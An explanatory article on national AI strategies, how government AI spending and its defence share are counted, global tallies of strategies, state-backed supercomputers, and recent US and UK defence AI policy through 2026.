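# National AI strategies and the defence share of government AI spending

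## What national AI strategies are and how governments pay for AI

A national AI strategy is a published government plan that sets goals for artificial intelligence across a whole country, usually with named programmes and sometimes with money. Dozens of governments have issued one since 2017. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the new strategies in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The largest governments have been putting more of their AI money into their armed forces. Estimates of the defence share of American AI spending range from about a tenth to almost all of it, mostly because analysts count different things.

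Definitions of a national AI strategy are fairly loose. Our World in Data's dataset *AI Policy (AI Index, 2023)* covers policy documents whose stated aim is to support AI development while maximising its benefits for society. In the World Bank handbook *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Bergman and Appaya (2025) distinguish three terms that officials often use interchangeably. A strategy sets the vision and priorities, a policy turns them into specific rules and initiatives, and governance refers to the frameworks that keep AI use responsible. Bergman and Appaya do not assume that every country needs a strategy. Some governments work through agency rules, codes of conduct and executive orders, and others include AI in a wider digital plan. A country with no AI strategy may therefore still spend heavily on AI.

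A national AI strategy, unlike an AI law, is not legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries that also tracks AI policy worldwide, lists the two separately in its policy database, under "National strategies, agendas and plans" and "Emerging AI-related regulation". In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a strategy for innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and in September Italy became the first EU member state to pass its own AI law. A strategy can still come with binding measures. The White House issued three executive orders alongside its plan, and these bind federal agencies.

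A defence AI strategy covers only the armed forces. A defence ministry normally writes it and pays for it out of the defence budget. A national strategy may discuss defence at length or leave it out, and leaving it out is weak evidence about what the military is doing.

A national AI strategy does not always come with its own budget. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 EU member states had adopted national AI strategies, but only 12 had dedicated budgets for them, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The others paid for AI through individual ministries' programmes or out of general digital funds. An OECD (2026) worksheet for governments to assess their own AI policies has separate questions on whether they have a strategy and whether that strategy has a multi-year line in the national budget. When a strategy does state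 a total, the figure may include private investment as well as government spending. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared the strategies of 25 countries and found that public-private partnerships were the main channel for investment in research capacity and computing.

### Following one sum of money

Public money is easier to trace in American records than in European ones, so this example is American. Suppose a strategy includes a $100 million programme for AI that reads X-rays in military hospitals. Nobody can spend any of that money yet, and the only record of the programme is the strategy itself.

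The next step is the budget request, which is what a department or the president asks the legislature to fund. For example, the president might ask for $80 million for the coming fiscal year, which in the United States runs from 1 October to 30 September. The request appears in the president's budget and in the volumes that departments publish to justify it, but the legislature has not yet approved the money.

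Congress then often passes two kinds of act, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), its adviser on costs, calls authorization acts and appropriation acts. An authorization act sets up or continues a programme and may state how much Congress is allowed to provide later. An appropriation act approves money for a department to spend. If Congress authorizes $80 million and appropriates $60 million, the department has $60 million. Congress can also provide money outside the yearly appropriations through a special budget law, a route called reconciliation. The acts are public, and agencies report what is in their accounts every month to USAspending, the government's spending website.

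The department now has to turn the $60 million into agreements. Agencies use contracts to buy goods or services and grants to fund research or another public purpose without buying a product. They can also use other transaction agreements, which are flexible deals outside normal procurement rules, mostly for prototypes. In this example, the department gives a university a $15 million grant to study errors in machine-read X-rays and signs a software contract with a company. The contract has a potential value, or ceiling, of $150 million, the most it could be worth if the department used every option and placed every order. The ceiling can exceed the appropriation because the department has not promised to spend that amount. USAspending gets contract data from the Federal Procurement Data System and grant data from a different system, and it provides them in separate files, so an analyst who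 downloads only the contract file will miss the grants.

The department places a first order of $20 million under the contract. That order and the $15 million grant are both obligations, money the government has legally committed to pay under a contract or grant. The remaining $25 million of the appropriation lapses if the department does not obligate it in time, usually within one or several years. The *Federal Spending Guide* (2023), a government guide for users of USAspending, also describes negative entries, or de-obligations, which reduce obligations to correct errors or when projects cost less than expected.

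The last step is payment, which budget officials call an outlay. If the company has finished a quarter of its first order by the end of the year, the department pays it $5 million. Few counts of AI spending use outlays, partly because not all agencies had to report them for individual awards until fiscal 2022.

So a news story could report "AI spending" on the same programme as $100 million, $80 million, $60 million, $150 million, $35 million or $5 million. The gap between ceiling and obligation causes the most trouble. In June 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) signed an other transaction agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for prototype AI in both office work and combat. OpenAI gave the deal's ceiling as $200 million. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which the contract database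 HigherGov reproduces, the obligation at signing was $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling, though the Pentagon could commit more later. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade outlet, contrasted the deal's completion date of July 2026 with those of other large Pentagon technology contracts, some of which spread their headline sums over a decade.

In Britain and the EU, public records often cover only an earlier stage of spending. Governments there often buy through framework agreements, which set the suppliers, terms and maximum value for separate orders that departments place later. Procurement notices usually give the maximum value but often omit how long the agreement lasts. Stanford HAI collects these notices from the EU's tender database and from British ones, but has no comparable source for European grants. It therefore reports American and European totals separately. A ratio between the two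 would compare American commitments with European maximum values.

### The defence share

The defence share is a fraction:

defence share = government AI spending by or for the armed forces ÷ all government AI spending

Both parts must use the same definition and cover the same period. The figures below are invented and cover one country in one year, in millions of dollars.

| What the analyst counts | Defence | Civilian | Defence share |
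|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, contracts labelled as AI | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Obligations, contracts for AI and for systems that depend on it | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Obligations, contracts and grants labelled as AI | 70 | 280 | 20% |
| Ceilings, contracts labelled as AI | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The top row uses a narrow definition, which counts only items labelled as AI. A broad definition adds systems that depend on AI, such as drones, targeting networks and the computing behind them. In the example, this adds $240 million to military spending. The same definition must apply to civilian departments, where it adds $60 million for things like the computers behind weather forecasts, and the military share rises to 75%. Using the broad definition only for military spending would mix two definitions and give $300 million out of $340 million, or 88%.

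Counting grants lowers the defence share, because civilian science agencies give out most research money. Adding $250 million of grants, only $10 million of it military, reduces the share to 20%, even though the armed forces' own contracts are unchanged. In American records, the Pentagon likewise pays for most AI contracts but few AI grants.

Counting contract ceilings raises the defence share in the last row because the example assumes that the defence ministry signs long umbrella deals and the civilian departments sign small fixed ones. That assumption has some basis. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, found $7.2 billion obligated under recent American AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, nearly all of it the Pentagon's. The defence share of ceilings is therefore a reasonable guide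 to what the armed forces have left themselves room to buy, but a poor guide to what they have bought.

A rising defence share does not by itself show whether civilian spending is growing or shrinking. If, a year after the figures in the third row, civilian spending had grown from $280 million to $350 million and defence spending from $70 million to $350 million, the defence share would have risen from 20% to 50% even though civilian departments had a quarter more money. Something like this happened in the contracts that Denford and colleagues collected. Between their 2024 and 2026 reviews, the potential value of AI contracts at the Department of Health and Human Services grew about fivefold, from $27 million to $138 million, while its portion of the federal total fell from roughly 0.6% to 0.15%. (Some of that growth is because the later review covers about 30 months of contracts and the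 earlier one about 20.) The defence share rose over the same period, while the potential value of NASA's AI contracts fell from $47 million to $45 million.

### Why some spending resists sorting

The first difficulty is that AI software can be dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. In the X-ray programme, a defence budget pays for software that reads scans, which is plainly medicine. The OpenAI agreement is also mixed, ranging from health care for service members and their families to cyber defence. Analysts mostly classify spending by who pays, because every award record names an agency and few give much detail about the eventual use. Under that rule, the hospital software counts as defence, while a supercomputer funded by a science ministry and shared with weapons designers counts as civilian. The rule therefore overstates defence spending in some cases and understates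 it in others, and there is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Secrecy mostly hides defence spending. Agencies do not publish details of classified purchases, and *About the Data* (2025), the government's notes on USAspending, lists the Intelligence Community Management Account among the bodies that do not report to the site. If intelligence work counts as defence, which depends on the definition used, public records understate military spending. According to the same notes, Pentagon contract data arrive late, so a count that runs up to last month will also understate defence.

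Governments also buy AI as part of larger purchases. A navy that buys a warship may get target-recognition software with it, at no separate price. Denford and colleagues found their contracts by searching descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". That method misses the warship, and it counts the full value of an office-software contract in which AI is one feature among many. Industry codes are little help, because two broad codes covered 98% of the spending they found. Stanford HAI limits the overcounting by including only American obligations made after AI first appears in an award. Civilian budgets have the same problem. Most EU countries fund AI within wider digital programmes, and the OECD found that the lack of any AI tag on EU funds makes it hard to track spending or compare countries.

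Some researchers estimate AI investment instead of relying on labels. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD working paper, starts from national accounts and multiplies each category of investment by an "AI intensity" derived from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. Roughly, if one programmer in twenty works on AI, a twentieth of what a country spends on programming counts as AI investment. This method captures AI spending bundled into other purchases, which a keyword search would miss. It is less promising for estimating the defence share, because patents and degrees are seldom labelled military or civilian.

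### Kinds of evidence

Strategy documents show what governments intended and were willing to say in public, but very little about money. Contract and grant records show who committed how much to whom, and when, but only for work that is public and recognisably AI. Budgets include salaries and in-house work that award records omit, though a request shows only what a government wanted to spend and an appropriation only what it was allowed to spend. For countries that publish little, above all China, outside estimates may be the only figures available, and their accuracy depends on their assumptions. Alliance commitments record what members have promised each other, usually for defence as a whole, with no separate figure for AI. Economic studies examine whether military spending on AI adds to civilian research and industry or draws people and funds away from them, which spending totals cannot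 show.

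## Counts of national AI strategies worldwide

Roughly 90 countries and territories now have a national AI strategy, a little under half of the world's countries. This is an estimate because the organisations that track them disagree about particular countries, and the newest edition of the best-known count doesn't include a total.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* lists 75 national AI strategies released by January 2024. Canada published the first in March 2017.

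| Year | New strategies | Running total | Countries include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 3 | Canada, China, Finland |
| 2018 | 6 | 9 | France, Germany, India |
| 2019 | 24 | 33 | Japan, Russia, United States |
| 2020 | 14 | 47 | Indonesia, Poland, Saudi Arabia |
| 2021 | 14 | 61 | Brazil, United Kingdom, Vietnam |
| 2022 | 6 | 67 | Italy, Jordan, Thailand |
| 2023 | 8 | 75 | Azerbaijan, Benin, Rwanda |

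Later sources report strategies in 13 countries missing from this list. Senegal and Tajikistan published theirs in 2023, according to Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, a yearly ranking from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its 2026 index, adds Costa Rica, Jamaica, Nepal, Nigeria and Sri Lanka. The Tashkent Times, summarising the 2024 Oxford Insights ranking, adds Uzbekistan and Zambia. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), in the 2025 edition of that ranking, add Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Kenya and New Zealand. Mexico should probably come off the list, since the 2026 Stanford chapter describes its strategy as still under development. Adding the 13 to the original 75 and removing Mexico gives 87. The true number could be higher, because the later sources give examples rather than full lists,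 or lower, if some of the 75 were never really national AI strategies.

### Why the totals differ

For the 2024 list, the Stanford team searched government websites, the OECD's policy database and news reports for every country, and acknowledged that it might have missed some strategies. Earlier editions clearly missed some. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted Canada and "more than 30" other countries and regions by December 2020, whereas the 2024 list has 47 for the same date. Counts for the most recent years in any such series are therefore likely to rise as researchers find strategies they overlooked, and the fall after 2021 may be smaller than it looks. Some of the fall is real, though. Hankins and colleagues also found fewer new strategies in 2023, mainly because richer countries published fewer.

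For its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI added its own updates to data from Oxford Insights and presented the result as a map coloured by year of adoption. The map's key starts in 2019, so readers cannot use it to trace growth since 2017.

Oxford Insights' 2025 ranking scores 195 governments on 69 indicators of how well they can use AI to benefit the public, and having a strategy is only part of the score. Oxford Insights also sells advice to governments, including on strategy, so it has some interest in the subject seeming important, though it is easy enough to check whether a strategy has been published. Iida and colleagues do not count a wider digital plan that includes some AI as a national AI strategy, so they list none for Tonga or the Solomon Islands. However, their figure of 29 sub-Saharan African countries includes strategies "in place or under development", and the sources above name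 only 11 of the region's countries as having published one.

The OECD's database contains policies of all kinds, so its total is much larger. In March 2025 the old version, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), held over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. Its replacement has over 1,300 from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Neither 69 nor 80 is the number of countries with a strategy, because a country can appear for a research grant or a set of ethics guidelines, and some contributors to the new version are not countries. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) explains that official contact points supply and update many of the entries, so coverage depends partly on how diligently each government reports its policies. The economics consultancy Oxera found gaps when it built its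 *AI Policy Map* (2026) from the same data, and added missing policies by hand.

These sources also borrow from each other. Stanford used the OECD's database in 2024 and Oxford Insights' data in 2026, so when two of them agree on a country, the agreement may come from a single original entry. The disagreements are more informative:

| Country | Stanford's 2024 list | Another account |
|---|---|---|
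| Ethiopia | Published 2023 | Still to come in December 2023 (Hankins and colleagues) |
| Ghana | Published 2022 | Formalised 2024 (Tashkent Times) |
| Israel | Published 2023 | First strategy April 2025 (Iida and colleagues) |
| Mexico | Published 2018 | Under development (Stanford HAI, 2026) |
| Senegal | In development | Published 2023 (Hankins and colleagues) |

A strategy often goes through a draft, a consultation and formal approval, sometimes over several years, and the trackers probably count it at different stages. This affects the totals even in the EU, where records are good. Stanford's 2024 list includes all 27 member states, three more than the OECD counted almost a year later. Croatia may be one of the three. The 2024 list dates its strategy to 2020, but Iida and colleagues report that in May 2025 a Croatian minister announced a national AI plan for 2026–2028. The list also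 has North Korea under 2020 and leaves out South Korea, whose science ministry has published a national AI strategy, probably because the two were confused.

### The shift towards emerging economies

Stanford HAI lists several emerging economies as recent adopters, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria in Africa, Nepal and Sri Lanka in Asia, and Costa Rica and Jamaica in Latin America and the Caribbean. The chapter does not give the numbers behind its "more than half" figure for 2024, and it switches between the terms "emerging" and "lower-income" economies, which are different groups.

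The change began before 2024. Sorting Stanford's 2024 list by World Bank income group gives a rough test. Countries below the high-income line published about a quarter of the new strategies in 2019, then 8 of 14 in 2021, 4 of 6 in 2022 and 6 of 8 in 2023. Many of the earlier strategies came from upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand. Poorer countries became prominent in 2023, when low- and lower-middle-income countries accounted for half of the strategies published or announced, by Hankins and colleagues' count. They name Rwanda as the first low-income country to publish a strategy, but on Stanford's list the first is Sierra Leone, in 2019.

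The shift occurred partly because most rich countries published their first strategies between 2017 and 2021. New Zealand, the last OECD member without one, published its own in 2025, so any further first strategies have to come from outside the OECD. High-income governments are now mostly revising existing strategies, as are some middle-income ones, including Egypt, Colombia and Peru, which have all released updates.

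Outside help has also made strategies easier to produce. Rwanda and Senegal wrote theirs with support from international organisations, including a German development programme and the World Economic Forum. UNESCO said in 2023 that it would work with an initial 50 countries, mostly developing ones, to put its AI ethics recommendations into practice. The African Union endorsed a continental strategy in 2024, which Kenya's strategy cites as a framework. Help with drafting does not fund implementation, so the number of strategies can rise much faster than the budgets for carrying them out.

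Iida and colleagues found no formal AI strategy in Afghanistan, Turkmenistan or most small Pacific island states. Fiji plans to have one in 2027. South Africa, the top-ranked sub-Saharan country in Iida and colleagues' index, was still developing its strategy when Stanford compiled its 2026 edition. The Bahamas, Panama and Venezuela were still developing theirs when Oxford Insights compiled its own edition.

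### AI sovereignty and state-backed supercomputers

Many recent strategies aim for what governments call AI sovereignty, a state's ability to make its own decisions about the AI it builds, buys and uses. Stanford HAI divides it into computing infrastructure, data, models, applications and people. The usual argument for domestic computing infrastructure is that export controls, a diplomatic dispute or a supply chain failure could cut off access to foreign machines, leaving public agencies, researchers and local firms without service at the same time.

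Governments take different approaches to AI strategy. India has bought 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, against an original target of 10,000. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched a company, HUMAIN, to work on everything from data centres to applications. Other governments pool their efforts. Chile leads work on Latam-GPT, an open language model for Latin America, and the EU is funding open models in its 24 official languages. The United States, which already has most of the leading AI companies, has an executive order promoting exports of American AI technology, so its strategy partly depends on other countries buying AI from abroad.

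The most concrete measure is the number of state-backed AI supercomputers. Stanford's chart counts those that are public or public-private, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large GPU clusters for training advanced models.

| Region | Clusters in 2025 | Change since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | Sharp rise, no 2018 figure in the text |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 | Up from 3 |
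| North America | 41 | Nearly sevenfold |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 | About fourfold |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 | Doubled or tripled |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 | Doubled or tripled |
| South Asia | 2 | Doubled or tripled |

China has about 40% of the 210 clusters. Europe's growth comes largely from EuroHPC, a joint programme through which governments share the cost of supercomputers. The South Asian figure is 2 in the chapter's chart but 3 in Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chart. With numbers this small, one machine greatly changes the growth rate.

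The counts have several weaknesses as a measure of sovereignty. Stanford HAI calls them a proxy because the dataset covers high-end training capacity, not a country's whole computing power. The dataset also leaves out planned machines, including several in the regions at the bottom of the table. The counts do not reflect size either. JUPITER, which started work in Germany in 2025 as Europe's first exascale computer (able to do a billion billion calculations a second), would count as one cluster, the same as a machine many times smaller. The Chinese number is probably the least certain, since outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government is doing, a difficulty Iida and colleagues raise about their own ranking. The chart does not separate military machines from civilian ones, so it cannot be used to work out the defence share.

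Private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing, and governments can rent it through commercial cloud services. Some of the infrastructure that governments present as sovereign also comes from abroad. OpenAI has announced versions of its Stargate data-centre project in countries including Argentina, India, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and the American chipmaker Nvidia builds "AI factories" with local telecoms companies. A domestic data centre gives a government legal authority over the building and its data, but the chips, and sometimes the models, still come from a foreign supplier.

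Data rules cost much less than supercomputers and are distributed quite differently. By 2024 sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures that require certain data to stay in the country or restrict its transfer abroad, second only to East Asia and the Pacific with 77. North America had 3. Yet the supercomputer chart has no line for sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern for model releases is closer to that for computing. Between 2018 and 2025 the cumulative number of releases rose from 237 to 1,618 in the United States and from 127 to 666 in Europe and Central Asia, while South Asia reached 21 and Latin America 2. These figures leave out a good deal of work in poorer regions, including a growing set of small models for African languages.

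### Whether governments carry out their strategies

Stanford HAI describes its own strategy count as showing "policy intent rather than actual progress". The count gives a funded programme with a deadline the same weight as a document that a ministry no longer acts on. It does not show how much money a government set aside, whether any of it went to the armed forces, or whether the government carried out the strategy.

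Evidence on those questions is much thinner. The clearest figure is still the OECD's for the EU, where only half of the countries with a strategy had a dedicated budget for it. This is a good measure of funding, but it covers only a wealthy region with unusually good reporting, and a budget does not show that projects were completed. An earlier paper, *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020), analysed the investment plans in 15 European strategies to see how far they would benefit society as a whole. The analysis was qualitative and covered only planned investments, so it cannot show whether governments made them.

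Outside Europe the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. Iida and colleagues conclude that dedicated AI funding "remains a gap in many settings", but do not quantify the gap. They report that Türkiye has not met commitments it made in its national strategy several years ago. India, by contrast, bought almost four times as many GPUs as it first planned. The review of sub-Saharan Africa by Iida and colleagues comes closer to a systematic check, but it covers documents rather than results. It finds that 13 countries commit to monitoring the risks of AI, and 4 of them set out in detail how they would assess those risks.

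Canada has the longest record to examine. Its 2017 strategy came with 125 million Canadian dollars (about US$97 million at the 2020 exchange rate), and CIFAR, the research institute responsible for it, publishes progress reports. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* cites one from November 2020 that describes substantial growth in Canadian AI. However, CIFAR was assessing its own programme, and AI was growing quickly almost everywhere in those years, with or without a national strategy. A convincing evaluation would need a comparison, either with similar countries that had no strategy or with fields the money did not reach. Measurement is at an early stage in general; *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* appeared in 2025, eight years after the first strategy.

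Surveys of governments' own use of AI partly show what happens after a country adopts a strategy. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, published in 2026, nearly all OECD countries have a strategy for AI in government, and 30 of 36 have at least one institution in charge of governing it. Of the 36, 32 offer officials some AI training, but only 13 offer any on using AI in public services. The OECD also found that governments struggle to measure the effects of their AI projects, which leaves them with many pilots that are unlikely to expand. In a World Bank survey of 60 economies across all income levels, officials' use of AI was often informal and limited to individual tasks, and it was spreading faster than official guidance.

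## What the strategies say about defence

Governments usually either put civilian and military AI aims in a single national document or publish one strategy for research, business and public services and another for defence. The choice affects estimates of the defence share, because the total in a mainly civilian strategy includes almost no military funding, however much the country spends on military AI.

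| Country | National text | Defence in that text | Separate defence text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan (2025) | Section on the Pentagon, plus secure data centres for military use | Pentagon AI strategy (2026) |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | No section on the armed forces | Defence AI Strategy (2022), Strategic Defence Review (2025) |
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | One of six main tasks | None public |
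| India | National Strategy for AI (2018) | Outside the five priority sectors | Recommendations of a 2018 task force |
| Saudi Arabia | National Strategy for Data and AI (2020) | Outside the five priority sectors | None public |

### The United States

The first American pair of national and defence AI strategies began with President Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI, signed on 11 February 2019. The Pentagon published its own strategy the next day, "in concert with" the order, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). The order covered research budgets, government data, computing time for researchers and guidance for regulators. The Pentagon's text was an unclassified summary of a longer strategy. One of its five priorities was to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

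President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt mostly with civilian risks such as fraud and discrimination, but its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The order also commissioned a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. That memorandum, NSM-25, came out a year later, along with a list of forbidden uses that included taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

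Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later. The new order made American dominance in AI a national policy goal, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after the new order was signed.

America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, is a national strategy that includes some defence measures. Under innovation, the White House asked the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, set up a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Under infrastructure, it asked for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Most of the rest concerns regulation, electricity, exports and skilled workers. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* highlighted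 the claim that winning the AI race is a national security and economic imperative. That claim is broad enough to cover almost any civilian measure, so the word "security" is a poor guide to how much of the plan is military. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, summarised the plan for Congress in January 2026, he gave its priorities as removing barriers to innovation, energy dominance and exports, none of which is military.

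The military detail is in the Pentagon's own strategy, a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. In it the Department of War (2026) aligns itself with the Action Plan and sets out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The core is a set of seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
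- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI simulations.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, and its description is too vague to say much more.
- GenAI.mil gives leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.
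- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Each project has one leader, who reports monthly and had six months to show users a first version. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mostly office software, but they count as defence spending because the Pentagon pays for them.

Hegseth also changed what the Pentagon wants from its suppliers. New models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and the ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion in future purchases. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", which stops suppliers from adding their own restrictions. Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", whereas in 2019 safety was one of five priorities.

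Supplier restrictions led to a public dispute early in 2026. Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as Denford and colleagues recount. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. Agencies must make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

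NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. It has four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and eleven tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. One task was to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September. Both the memorandum and the January strategy have a classified annex.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and censorship, and it makes commanders responsible for compliance. But these duties are general and mostly require obeying existing law, whereas the Biden administration had a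 list of specific forbidden uses. Trump left the details to a governance policy that officials had to write by September, so the June text alone doesn't show how much protection remains.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a separate order issued three days earlier, directs officials to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the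 industry had wanted 14.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likens this to the requirement that Trump had revoked in 2025. The resemblance is loose, because Biden's order made companies report their own test results, whereas Trump's lets them choose whether to give the government access to the model itself for cyber testing. The order also rules out any mandatory licence. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

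The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August. Congress requires a science strategy to accompany each National Security Strategy, and this was the first to carry its title since 1995, according to Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. The document names AI and autonomy as one of three battlefield priorities, alongside undersea warfare and space. It also lists them among twelve enabling technologies and among technologies that could transform security altogether, the latter with a reference to artificial general intelligence. Under the strategy, agencies should fund work in these areas faster and help federally funded researchers understand military needs, through classified briefings where appropriate. Grants that civilian agencies award on this basis would still count as civilian spending.

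The most recent steps are organisational. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could change the defence share substantially if AI spending is defined broadly enough to include drones, but hardly at all under a narrow definition, which excludes most of them.

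### The United Kingdom

Britain also started with two documents. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan for research, skills, business and regulation. It left the armed forces to the Defence AI Strategy, which the Ministry of Defence (MoD) published in June 2022. The MoD aimed to make the forces "AI-ready", adopt AI quickly, strengthen British suppliers and influence international rules.

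A companion policy from 2022, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, covered ethics and promised "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has compared its wording with that of later rules. JSP 936, the MoD's directive on AI from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight". The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. "Oversight" sounds weaker than "control", but these phrases alone don't show whether a system has an operator or how long that operator has to stop a strike.

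In 2025 outsiders wrote both of the main British texts. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January, and the government agreed to carry out all 50 of its recommendations. They cover computing capacity, data, skills, AI in public services and a unit to support British AI companies. The plan has no section on the armed forces. The former NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill and General Sir Richard Barrons wrote the Strategic Defence Review, published in June. The government endorsed all 62 of their recommendations, according to the House of Lords Library (2026).

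The defence review discusses AI throughout. It recommends an "integrated force" in which people, conventional weapons and autonomous systems share data, and calls greater use of autonomy and AI an "immediate priority" for the conventional forces. It also recommends that the MoD buy new technology far faster, with contracts for commercial products signed within three months. That is closer to the Pentagon's emphasis on speed than anything in Clifford's plan, which is mainly about growth.

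British civilian and defence policy have since moved closer together. The government's Defence Industrial Strategy of 2025 treats sovereign capability, meaning the ability to act without relying on foreign suppliers, as "the cornerstone of national security". Clifford's support unit became the Sovereign AI Unit, which belongs to the technology department but aims to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign providers for security-critical AI. In March 2026 a directive to all departments classified AI as critical to national security and told them to favour British suppliers. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the American think tank CSIS, describes these measures. The unit's money is civilian by the usual test of who pays, although some of it serves much the same ends as the MoD's.

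The MoD's standard contracts do not cover everything its AI rules call for. JSP 936 calls for clear ownership of intellectual property and continued access to data, algorithms and models. But CSIS points out that the MoD's standard contract terms date from a time of patents and technical drawings, and do not cover training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The directive also calls for monitoring throughout a system's life, because a model that passed its tests can get worse as conditions change. No standard contract term requires suppliers to do this. In April 2026 the MoD opened a three-month fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf products, but it still has no procurement route specifically for AI.

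### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and both renamed them in 2025. These institutes are a good place to check whether governments are turning AI safety into a branch of defence.

The British change came first. On 11 February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed at a summit in Paris. British officials complained that the declaration did too little on national security. Three days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The stated aim was to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute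 would work with the MoD's science laboratory and, on criminal misuse, with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start.

In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the change partly by complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Even so, the tasks he gave the centre were largely about security, including testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign ones.

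In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected to the loss of work on bias, which can affect people when public bodies or employers use AI to make decisions about them. Before the US institute was renamed, *Wired* reported that officials had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the instructions they gave to its research partners.

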